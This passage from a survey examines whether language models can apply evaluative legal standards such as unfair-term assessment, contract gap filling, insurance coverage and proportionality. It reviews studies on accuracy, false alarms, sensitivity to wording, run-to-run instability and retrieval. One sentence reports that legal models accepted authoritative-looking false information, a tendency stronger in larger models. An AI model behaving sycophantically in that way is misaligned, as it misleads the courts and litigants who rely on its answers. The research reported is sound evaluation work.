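Of 1,000 ordinary clauses, about 109 would be unfair. BERT would find 97 of them and wrongly flag about 103 others, while o3-mini would find 100 and wrongly flag about 134. Training still helps, but by much less than the published scores suggest. With either model, more than half of the flagged clauses that a consumer lawyer would have to read would be ones the annotators had not marked as unfair.

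False alarms were also the main problem in the newest test, from November 2026. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model, a prompt describing CLAUDETTE's eight categories and tested it on 350 clauses, about half of them unfair. They chose fair clauses that contained typical trigger words, such as "discretion", so a model could not do well just by spotting those words. Gemini found 95 per cent of the unfair clauses, but it also flagged 29 per cent of the lawful notices about contract changes and 51 per cent of the lawful clauses on liability and the scope of the service.

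Badhe and Tiwari then had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, study the smaller model's mistakes on 480 labelled clauses and write a short list of rules, with exceptions to check first. With 11 rules added to the prompt, $F_1$ for telling unfair clauses from fair ones rose from 80 to 86 per cent, and Gemini wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the lawful notices about changes. This is somewhat like concretisation, since broad wording acquires narrower rules and exceptions from decided examples. But annotators decided these examples, and the rules added information about how those annotators had separated fair clauses from unfair ones.

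### Gemini and the middle category

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) kept the three grades separate. It tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with three prompts on 300 clauses in each of four languages (English, German, Italian and Polish).

The first prompt only asked for a grade. Accuracy ranged from 43 per cent in Italian to 52 per cent in Polish, and many of the wrong answers were one grade too lenient. The second prompt told Gemini to ignore tone and politeness and consider only the legal implications and the effect on consumers. Accuracy improved, but Gemini still rarely chose "clearly unfair", so its answers now leaned towards the middle. The third prompt also told Gemini not to hesitate to choose a strong grade if the clause imposed "a significant imbalance or limitation". Accuracy reached 61 to 66 per cent,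 but Gemini now graded some clauses too harshly.

Ioannou and colleagues suggest that models without legal grounding fall back on safe answers, and that text on the public web tends not to be accusatory. That may be right, but the prompts differed in content as well as in assertiveness. The first two left out "significant imbalance", which is part of the legal test in Article 3(1). The middle grade, "potentially unfair", is also an odd target. If these annotators used it as CLAUDETTE's did, it sometimes meant that the Court had not ruled, so a model that preferred a firmer answer was not necessarily misjudging the clause.

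Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and Google has replaced it several times. The same researchers found that its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 74 per cent on multiple-choice law exam questions in English, compared with 48 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They did not test the successor on the terms of service, so the study is weak evidence of how a current model would grade them.

### One clause under Article 3(1)

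Juttu and colleagues also ran BERT on clauses from real websites. One clause it flagged lets plagramme.com "modify the terms at any time, at its sole discretion" by updating the page. Under the clause, users should check the page from time to time and stop using the site if they disagree.

BERT produces only a label and a probability, so the reasons in the paper are the researchers' own. They point out that the site need not notify anyone, that users have to look for changes themselves, and that their only remedy is to leave. All three reasons come from the wording of the clause, which covers only part of what Article 3(1) requires a court to consider:

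| Question under Article 3(1) | What the clause shows | What a court would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parties negotiate the term individually? | It appears on a public page, so almost certainly not | Whether this customer made a separate agreement |
| Is there an imbalance in rights and obligations? | Only the provider can change the terms, and it needs no reason | Whether another clause requires notice or offers a refund |
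| Is the imbalance significant, and does it harm the consumer? | The power has no stated limit | What the customer has paid or stored, and what leaving would cost |
| Is the term contrary to good faith? | Very little | How the provider sold the service, the parties' bargaining power, and whether competitors offered better terms |

The Directive's annex makes the textual part easier by listing examples of terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a supplier alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it. It exempts some open-ended contracts if the supplier has to give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. A classifier can look for a stated reason, a notice period and a right to leave, and the plagramme.com clause includes only the right to leave.

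Whether a clause is fair also depends on the customer, but a label attached to the sentence has to be the same for everyone. Suppose two people accept the same clause on a website. One uses the site once for free and can leave at no cost. The other has paid for a year in advance and keeps important documents there, so "stop using the site" is a much poorer remedy because it may mean losing money and files. Lippi and colleagues make the same point about a mutual right to end the contract, which might be fair in general but unfair if the consumer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

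This matters less when a consumer organisation or authority challenges a standard term, which EU countries allow without waiting for a particular customer to sue. The challenge concerns the term as the business offers it to everyone, so the wording counts for more and the task is closer to what classifiers do. Even then, Lippi and colleagues leave the legal assessment to a lawyer.

There is also no technical reason to show a model only the clause. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) presents TermLens, a browser extension that compares a shop's terms with its payment page. One shop advertised a free product, but its terms signed buyers up for a fitness app at $86 a month, which the payment page did not mention. Software can check whether the seller disclosed a charge at the moment of purchase, which is a fact about the bargaining. It would be harder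 to find out whether the buyer had a realistic alternative, but a court could give a model the same evidence about that as a judge would see.

### Filling in what the parties left out

Courts also use evaluative terms when a contract does not cover the disputed point. In the United States, they may supply a missing essential term that is "reasonable in the circumstances", and they also use the duty of good faith to fill gaps. Lawyers have long suspected that judges who fill such gaps impose their own preferences, since the rest of the contract gives little evidence of what the parties wanted.

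Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested that assumption by taking real contracts, hiding a clause and asking readers to predict what it provided. The reference answer was the clause the parties had signed. In one of three main scenarios, a musician cancels a concert after a fall, and the question is whether the booking agency still gets its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

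Across the three scenarios, 465 lay people chose the right answer from four options 55 per cent of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59 per cent of the time. Six models averaged 88 per cent, ranging from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions of the leading models have since appeared. On 119 other commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, the six models averaged 87 per cent.

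Part of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually say. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and gave only its title and the dispute, the models still scored 68 per cent. On a law firm's fee agreement they did no worse without the text, but on the musician's contract they fell almost to chance. Among the 119 contracts, they recovered 94 per cent of the clauses that followed the usual legal or market practice and 60 per cent of those that departed from it. (A model did the sorting into usual and unusual clauses, so Arbel and Hoffman treat this split as suggestive.)

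The models also tended to fail together. All six missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. To see what that means, suppose two models are each wrong on 13 per cent of contracts. With unrelated errors, both would be wrong on $0.13^2$, or 1.7 per cent. With a correlation of 0.54, both are wrong on

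$$0.13^2 + 0.54 \times 0.13 \times 0.87 \approx 0.078$$

or nearly 8 per cent. In other words, when one model is wrong, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the other is too. A judge who checked one model's answer against another's would get some reassurance, but far less than from two independent opinions, and least of all where the parties had agreed something unusual.

These results are impressive, but predicting the terms of a bargain is a different task from judging whether the bargain was fair. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas*, the store's contract kept every item as security until the customer had paid for all of them. If researchers hid that clause and a model restored it, the model would get a perfect score without addressing the question before the court, which was whether to enforce the clause. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their experiment shows little about openly normative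 questions, and they do not recommend that models write decisions.

### Known types and new ones

None of these studies compares models with courts' rulings on unconscionability or good faith, which would be the most direct test. An earlier study by Arbel and Hoffman, which Posner and Saran describe, used a royalty agreement that New York's highest court had ruled on, but the question was what a term meant, not whether it was fair. A useful collection of rulings would include clauses that courts upheld in one case and struck down in another because the circumstances differed. A model that had only learned which clauses look unfair would get half of those wrong. Researchers would also need to give the models the trial evidence, because a judge's published summary of the facts often reveals the result.

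Without such a test, the best evidence is how well models do when they aren't given a list of bad clauses, but most of the studies supplied one. Lippi and colleagues held back one contract at a time from training but never a whole type of clause, so their classifiers had always trained on other examples of the same eight types. Juttu and colleagues, and Badhe and Tiwari, described the types in their prompts.

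Tsai and colleagues tried it both ways with terms that could cost shoppers money. They started from the American Federal Trade Commission's definition of an unfair practice, which requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. From this they drew up a list of 22 types, such as restocking fees and automatic subscriptions, and three researchers used the list to label 489 terms. (They did not intend the labels as legal verdicts.)

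| What GPT-4o had | Unfavourable terms found | Benign terms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A plain definition | 73% | 59% |
| The list of types | 97% | 34% |
| The list and fine-tuning on 244 labelled terms | 92% | 2% |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing when it had only the definition. It did far better once it had the list, but the annotators had used the same list, so the later scores mostly measure how well it applied their criteria. The first score is also an imperfect measure of judgment, because GPT-4o may sometimes have taken a defensible view that differed from the list. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better with the definition alone.

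High agreement with labels therefore shows that a model can recognise types of term that somebody has already judged unfair. That is useful, because businesses keep using such terms and few consumers read them. Judging a new type of term is a different task, and in CLAUDETTE the researchers did it themselves. Lippi and colleagues added three categories to an earlier list of five types of unfair online term. One of the three covered clauses that bind people just for using a website. The EU's Court of Justice had never assessed such a clause, but they thought there was a good argument that it created an imbalance between the parties. The classifiers trained on their data were given that conclusion as a label, so they did not have to work out whether the clause was unfair from legal principles.

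## How far answers change with the wording, the model and the run

Two judges may properly disagree about whether a contract term is fair, because a general clause leaves them room to choose. It is much harder to defend a judge who would decide the same case differently if a lawyer rephrased the question. Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed Judge James Shull from the bench after he settled a difficult child custody case by tossing a coin. Either outcome might have been defensible, but a judge who has discretion must give reasons for the decision, and a coin toss is not a reason. A model whose answer depends on chance or word order has the same fault, even if it writes a persuasive opinion every time.

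### The same dispute, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compared leading models with Judge Shull, who tossed a coin to decide a visitation dispute. They took 500 US federal appeal decisions in which one judge had dissented, and used OpenAI's o1 to condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The summaries changed the names and gave no hint of who had won. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

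A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The model o1, whose temperature users cannot lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. Nobody outside the companies knows why answers vary at zero temperature. One suspected cause is that different servers round numbers slightly differently.

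Counting a question as stable only if all 20 runs agree is a strict test. If a model names the same party 95 per cent of the time, it will do so in all 20 runs with a probability of only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, so the question would probably count as unstable. Yet two litigants with identical cases would get different results only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.5 per cent, of the time. If the runs split 14 to 6, the figure would be 42 per cent. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were near the mild end of this range. The questions were also hard by design, since each had divided real judges and o1 had instructions to make both sides equally strong.

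The way the answers differed is more worrying for general clauses. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question that made all three models unstable depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models upheld the restriction or struck it down according to whether they found this standard met. A judge applying "reasonable" or "unconscionable" has to do the same kind of weighing.

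The more stable models were not noticeably more accurate. Claude 3.5 was unstable on far fewer questions than GPT-4o, but it agreed with the court's actual decision 53 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Lawyers rarely word a question the same way twice, so it also matters whether a model's answer stays the same when the question is rephrased. Most tests of this concern ordinary meaning, or how ordinary speakers would understand a legal term. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and published the exchange in a separate opinion.

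Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this use on a larger scale in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), first released as *Not Ready for the Bench*. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions of the question reversed the order of "yes or no" or swapped options A and B. Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

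Across 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once in all but nine. One differing answer out of nine was enough to count, and one of the wordings was a double negative that people also find confusing. GPT-4, the most consistent model, was unanimous on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but it gave its own majority answer about 82 per cent of the time. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of the disputes. When the researchers added "not" to a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it, the share of customers whom the 70-billion-parameter Llama model treated as covered shifted by 44 percentage points.

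A party could reword a question until the model gives the desired answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues made subtle changes to Newsom's questions and got contrary answers.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4 came closest. It predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, using a cut-off that the researchers had set from the same human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17 per cent of people said she was covered.

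Most of the 15 models were small, and developers had trained them to do little beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's argument that exposure to huge amounts of text lets a model show how people use words. The results count against that argument but are weak evidence about the chatbots a judge would use in 2026.

### Abusive clauses and the word "disagree"

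One test of wording did include unfair contract terms. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun looked for the same tendency in five models. His material included 3,453 Polish clauses to classify as abusive or safe and 755 German clauses to classify as void or valid. The counts he published give these shares:

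| Question | Polish clauses called abusive, GPT-4o | Polish clauses called abusive, Llama 3.3 70B | German clauses called void, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the two labels fits? | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Is the clause abusive (or void)? | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| Do you agree that it is? | 57% | 71% | 31% |
| Do you disagree that it is? ("no" counts as abusive or void) | 25% | 9% | 31% |

A consumer organisation that used GPT-4o to screen the Polish clauses would have found 1,955 abusive clauses with one wording of the prompt and 865 with another. The difference between these totals may understate how many classifications changed, because a clause that changes from abusive to safe offsets one that changes from safe to abusive.

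Braun found no acquiescence bias. In English, where the tasks involved other legal and linguistic questions, the models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In Polish and German, the wording affected the answers, but not in a consistent direction. The models had to answer in one word, without working through the clause first, so a system that reasons at length might do better.

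### The dispute over generative interpretation

The best-known dispute about stability concerns *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which Arbel and Hoffman proposed that courts use models to help interpret contracts. They tested the idea on real cases and judged it "good enough for many cases" where courts now rely on more expensive methods. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran several of those experiments and argued that the method has a reliability gap and an epistemic gap.

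Small, irrelevant changes can reverse a model's answer. In one case, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first" as the next word in its answer. OpenAI later withdrew that model, and its recommended replacement gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

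The preference also depended on how the answer began. When GPT-3.5 wrote "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but when it wrote "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. When Grimmelmann and his co-authors turned the case into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 almost always picked option A, whichever date that was. They also asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's trampoline questions and got the opposite answer to his.

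Another case was about whether "flood" in an insurance policy included man-made floods. Arbel and Hoffman had measured how close various terms were to the policy clause in models' numerical representations of text. Grimmelmann and his co-authors changed two technical settings in this calculation, separately and together. Depending on the settings, the results contradicted the appeal court, supported it, were inconclusive or failed the experiment's own quality check.

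The epistemic gap is that a perfectly repeatable method may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a flawless survey asking people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is would reveal what they believe, but not the temperature. A court could get repeatable results by always using the same model and wording, but this could widen the epistemic gap because the court would then have to justify that choice.

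Arbel and Hoffman designed their later experiment partly to answer critics who had argued that nobody could check a model's interpretations because legal meaning has no accessible right answer. Models had to predict hidden contract clauses, and the clause that the parties had signed provided the right answer. Models with different training kept giving the same answers under various prompts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms of a contract, the predictions moved in the direction that the new terms implied. The experiment answers the critics well on what the parties agreed, but not on whether a term is fair.

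### From "landscaping" to "fair"

The reliability problems probably carry over to evaluative terms. A preference for "no" or for option A does not depend on the meaning of the disputed word, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear when the word is "unconscionable", and the Polish results suggest that such wording effects persist. The problems may even be worse for evaluative terms, because disputed cases under a general clause often have two plausible answers. Grimmelmann and his co-authors point out that when two answers are both plausible, meaning does little to help a model predict the next word, so other cues have more influence.

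The epistemic gap is wider too, because a survey can supply the reference answer for "landscaping" but only evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Some changes in an answer are reasonable, however. In the experiment on breaking a contract when a better offer comes along, which Vanderbilt Law School reported, researchers told some models to act as an attorney. This raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 advised breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, while GPT-5's advice did not change. A lawyer may properly give different advice from a layperson, but it is harder to see why the same instruction should push two models in opposite directions.

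Even a change in the expected direction can be hard to interpret. Posner and Saran acknowledge that they could not tell whether GPT-4o's responses to their prompts came from what the prompts said or from chance effects of the wording. Researchers could separate the two by testing several equivalent wordings of each instruction.

A judge's answer should also change when a relevant fact does. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plainest wording, and the researchers compare such models to a stopped clock. Tests of stability therefore need to change a relevant fact and check whether the model's answer changes.

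### Steadier models, with less certain gains in accuracy

Newer models that reason before answering seem steadier. GPT-5 gave the same legally correct result in all 200 of Posner and Saran's car accident runs, although they never varied the wording of the question. In 2026, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider came closer to repeating the older tests. They tried GPT-5 on material based on the same insurance disputes and collected new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not track people's judgments well enough.

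*Speaking of Language* (2026) describes the results so far similarly. The leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, and their answers correlate somewhat with people's, but they can still answer a yes-or-no question implausibly. So the reliability gap has narrowed, but the epistemic gap may have changed much less.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models reacted to superficial formatting and accepted false information that looked authoritative, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models.

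Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test on the models of late 2026, although their 500 questions and code are public. A repeat would be particularly useful if it picked out the questions that depend on an evaluative standard and asked each one several times and in several wordings.

### A steady answer to a divided question

A model can also fail by picking one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse" and argues that it bypasses the argument and challenge through which people normally settle such terms. Users lose sight of the other readings and may not realise that the case was borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible contains passages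 that arguably qualify, but a yes or no answer would hide how doubtful the classification is.

Courts also have to settle on one reading, so choosing one cannot by itself disqualify a model. But when a court chooses, an identifiable judge gives reasons, a colleague may dissent, and the losing party can usually appeal.

Suppose 100 competent judges consider a gym's cancellation fee, and 55 find it unfair while 45 would uphold it. A model that calls the fee unfair in all of 1,000 runs is perfectly stable and always matches the majority, but its answers don't show that 45 per cent of the judges disagree. A second model calls the fee unfair in 55 per cent of runs, so any two of its runs have a 49.5 per cent chance ($2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$) of contradicting each other. That inconsistency would make it a terrible judge, but its runs taken together would accurately show how judicial opinion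 is divided.

If 1,000 customers brought identical claims before randomly chosen human judges, about 550 would win and 450 would lose. With the first model, all 1,000 would win. That is arguably fairer, because the outcome would not depend on which judge heard the case. But the 450 decisions for the gym would also have been useful, since conflicting judgments give people grounds to appeal and give higher courts two reasoned positions to choose between. Without them, courts have less material with which to concretise the clause. And if the share of judges siding with the customer later fell to 45% while the model stayed the same, all 1,000 decisions would follow the minority view.

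In the survey by Patel and colleagues, the models' answers on reasonableness fell within a narrow range, so consulting several models may not reveal the split either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between models can be more troubling than disagreement, because it makes one reading look like the only correct one.

A better design would ask the model for one decision and, separately, for an estimate of how many judges would reject it. Early evidence on such estimates is discouraging. GPT-4o's forecasts of the judges' votes in the war crimes appeal barely changed between versions of the case, although one small group of judges voted very differently from the others. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, overestimated how much people agreed about the insurance disputes, but giving it a few examples reduced the error. Researchers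 could use the same disputes to test whether current models do better, because the data include how people divided on each one.

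## Tests of whether retrieval helps

Two research teams have each tested models on a set of cases both with and without material from past decisions. One team used human rights cases, and the other used Chinese criminal judgments.

### What a search can find

The useful documents for applying a general clause are mostly past rulings and commentaries that sort those rulings into typical cases. The statute adds little because the clause is usually only a few words long.

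A typical search program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the description of the new case and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Many programs also count shared keywords. Neither method checks whether a passage deals with the fact that decides the case.

Suppose a protest march spills onto a motorway and holds up traffic for two hours, and the police fine the marchers. A month later, lorry drivers park across the same motorway for two hours to stop the traffic. Descriptions of the two cases would share most of their words. But the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) says that states have more room to punish people who disrupt traffic intentionally, so the marchers' case would be a poor precedent for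 the drivers'. A ruling about farmers who deliberately blocked a port might be a better one, even if the word "motorway" never appeared in it.

*How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (2025) calls the resemblance that lawyers look for "legal-rational similarity". It describes a system that learns to predict which statutory articles apply to a case and uses those predictions to compare sentences from different cases. This worked better than comparing meaning alone. The method would presumably help less with a general clause, because hundreds of different disputes about good faith can fall under the same article.

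Similar wording can mislead a legal search. In *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset for testing legal search, about 67 per cent of the queries examined were closer in wording to some irrelevant paragraph than to any relevant one. Chance probably explains part of this, because each query had some 471,000 candidate paragraphs and a few irrelevant ones were likely to match it well. The published totals also imply that the check covered only about 69 queries. However, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) warns that shared words often give away the right passage in older tests, so search programs may do worse on harder questions than those tests suggest.

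Linna and Linna argue that a legal comparison of cases requires finding the principle that connects them, which courts do not label in their judgments. They also describe searches that favour higher courts or return only the law in force at the relevant time. Such a search could keep a model from relying on an outdated ruling, but it would not show whether a current ruling resembles the new dispute.

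A search program returns the nearest passages even when no earlier case is close, unless its designer sets a minimum score for a match. The model may then treat those passages as relevant because they came with the question.

### Thirteen cases on freedom of assembly

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested retrieval on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects peaceful assembly. A state may restrict an assembly only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To decide whether a restriction is necessary, the European Court of Human Rights asks if it answers a "pressing social need" and is proportionate to its aim. The Court considers the circumstances of each case and allows states some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation.

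This proportionality test is open-textured because the Convention does not specify how much disruption a city must tolerate, or how to weigh a blocked road against a protest. Two judges could agree on every fact about how the police broke up a demonstration and still disagree about whether the police needed to. The test belongs to public law, but a judge applying it has much the same kind of choice as one applying "fair" in a contract case.

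The models received the short case summary that the Court's staff circulate before a decision. In the published example, Turkish police used water cannon on an undeclared gathering on the highway to the Iraqi border, and one demonstrator fractured her hip. Each model had to generate an answer on whether the state had violated Article 11, with reasons. The reference answer was the Court's ruling.

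Engel and colleagues used 13 cases that the Court decided after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and counted GPT-5 as two models because they ran it at low and high reasoning effort. Each model decided the cases under six conditions:

- with only the summary;
- with an outline of the steps in the Court's test and 16 questions to consider;
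- with passages that a search program had picked from the Court's guide to Article 11;
- with material from a map of the doctrine, in which links connect each step of the test to legal questions, rulings and examples;
- with the passages and the map material side by side;
- with a plan that merged the two.

The search program ranked passages by meaning and by keywords, then combined the two rankings with the formula

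$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60 + r_1} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the passage's positions in the two lists. A passage that came third in both scores 0.0317 and beats one that came first in one and tenth in the other, which scores 0.0307. Another program then re-ranked the best 30 and kept up to 20, with no minimum score.

GPT-5 wrote the merged plan in three steps. It used the map to list the legal questions in the case, added the relevant passages under each question and noted any gaps, and then marked the questions likely to be decisive. It was instructed not to predict the outcome. The table gives the share of correct rulings.

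| Added material | All seven models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 77% | 64% | 85% |
| Steps of the test | 75% | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| Passages | 80% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Map | 87% | 92% | 87% | 85% |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Merged plan | 96% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

The outline of the test made no significant difference on average. The models probably knew the steps already, and knowing that a restriction must be "necessary" does not show whether a particular restriction was. The merged plan raised the average by about 23 percentage points.

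Plain passages helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the only two models that could not have seen the rulings in training, got every case right when given these passages. The other five gained nothing on average, because GPT-5's losses offset a large improvement by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 fell from 11 correct cases to 7 at high reasoning effort, and from 10 to 8 at low effort.

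Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved material makes up for weak reasoning, so a model that already reasons well has less to gain and may become less accurate. This describes the pattern but doesn't really explain it. Perhaps GPT-5 gave too much weight to passages about states' latitude. How the material was organised also seems to matter, since GPT-5 got all 13 cases right with the merged plan. Researchers could learn more by checking which passages GPT-5 relied on in the cases it got wrong only with retrieval.

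### How much the gain proves

The test used only thirteen cases. The average model's correct rulings rose from about 9.5 to 12.4, a gain of roughly three cases. The published standard error implies a plausible range of about 10 to 35 percentage points for that gain, and even that is probably too narrow with so few cases. Engel and colleagues added the merged plan after registering their original design, so its success is somewhat less convincing than if they had predicted it.

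The paper does not report how many of the 13 rulings found a violation. If nearly all did, always answering "violation" would have scored very well, and material that merely pushed the models towards that answer would have raised their scores without improving their legal judgment. Gemini 3 Pro got only 5 of the 13 right without help, so it may have been answering "no violation" too often.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Some of the rulings may have been in the training data of the five newer configurations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time with no added material. Engel and colleagues reply that adding doctrine would not have improved the results of a model that had simply memorised the rulings. Their argument rules out perfect recall, but a passage about similar facts could still help a model recall a ruling.

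The two older models avoid that problem in their own training, but the material they received may still have introduced it. GPT-5 wrote the plan for every model, and its training data run to September 2024, almost a year later than GPT-4o's. The passages came from a 2025 edition of the guide, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 11* page shows that the Court keeps selecting new judgments to add. If the 2025 edition covered any of the test cases, the search could have given the models the answer. GPT-5's poor results with the same passages are some evidence against this, since it would presumably have done better if the passages had contained the answers.

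The search may also have covered only a short text. It returned up to 20 blocks of three paragraphs, and the guide's chapter on assembly probably has a little over 100 paragraphs, judging by the 2023 edition. If the database contained only that chapter, as the map did, each model received up to about half of it. The experiment would then show that reading much of a good commentary can help, but not that the program can find the right precedent among thousands.

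Engel and colleagues had other models, rather than lawyers, do most of the grading of the written reasons, and chose these graders from the models they were testing. The average answer score, out of 1, rose from 0.64 with no added material to 0.68 with passages and 0.78 with the plan. Some of this increase was almost guaranteed, because the graders rewarded citations to specific paragraphs and the plan supplied them. A second, composite score shows a larger benefit but looks unreliable. The paper defines it as equal to the answer score when there is no retrieval, but the published composite scores for those conditions are a quarter lower.

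The quality of a ruling's reasoning was also a weak sign of whether its result was correct. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect ruling, the correct one would have the higher composite score only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A judge who checked drafts by the quality of their reasoning would therefore miss many wrong results.

Finally, few courts provide such convenient material. The Court's staff have already read the case law, selected the important rulings and grouped them in the guide under headings such as bans based on a protest's message, general bans on assembly, and the use of force to disperse a crowd. These groups are much like the case groups that German commentators developed for good faith. Without such a guide, a model would have to select and group the rulings itself or rely on another program to do it.

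### Writing the commentary from past rulings

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated that sorting in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*. Their system, ATRIE, uses published judgments to write commentaries on vague terms in Chinese statutes.

The system first finds the judgments that cite the relevant article and contain the exact term in the court's reasoning. A model discards judgments that only mention the term and extracts the court's explanation from the rest. Courts had applied the terms more than ten times as often as they had refused to, so the system samples the rulings to balance the two. From about 165 explanations per term, the model then writes an interpretation with conditions, examples of when the term does and doesn't apply, and factors for the judge to consider.

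This largely avoids the problem of textual similarity. The system summarises many rulings on the same term, so it does not have to find the one that most resembles a new dispute. For instance, Chinese law usually punishes theft from a "dwelling" more severely than ordinary theft. From the rulings, the system derived the rule that a dwelling must serve family life and be relatively isolated from the outside world, which excludes a workplace dormitory where employees only rest.

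Luo and colleagues chose 16 terms from criminal law. Ten were versions of "serious circumstances", which increases the sentence and is evaluative, like a general clause. Others, such as "dwelling" and "contract", are closer to Hart's "vehicle". To evaluate the commentaries, they gave a model the facts of 2,652 other cases and asked whether the term applied. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model from 2024. The last column gives a version of $F_1$ that keeps the most common kind of case from dominating the score.

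| What the model had besides the facts and the statute | Accuracy | Macro-$F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| Commentary by legal professionals | 72.1% | 65.3% |
| The Supreme People's Court's official interpretation | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| Commentary the model wrote without past cases | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Commentary written from past cases | 75.0% | 70.9% |

The past cases helped, but not by much. With the best commentary, three-quarters of the model's answers were right, while always answering "yes" would have been right about 67 per cent of the time. Much of the benefit came from learning when a term does not apply. The model answered "yes" about six times as often as "no" without commentary, and 2.7 times as often with the commentary from past cases, which is much closer to the courts' ratio of two to one.

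Two legal experts gave the system's commentaries an average of 7.21 out of 10, compared with 7.02 for those by legal professionals. They found the system's commentaries more comprehensive and easier to read but less accurate (7.18 against 7.68). The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so the small difference in the averages is little evidence that the system's commentaries are better overall.

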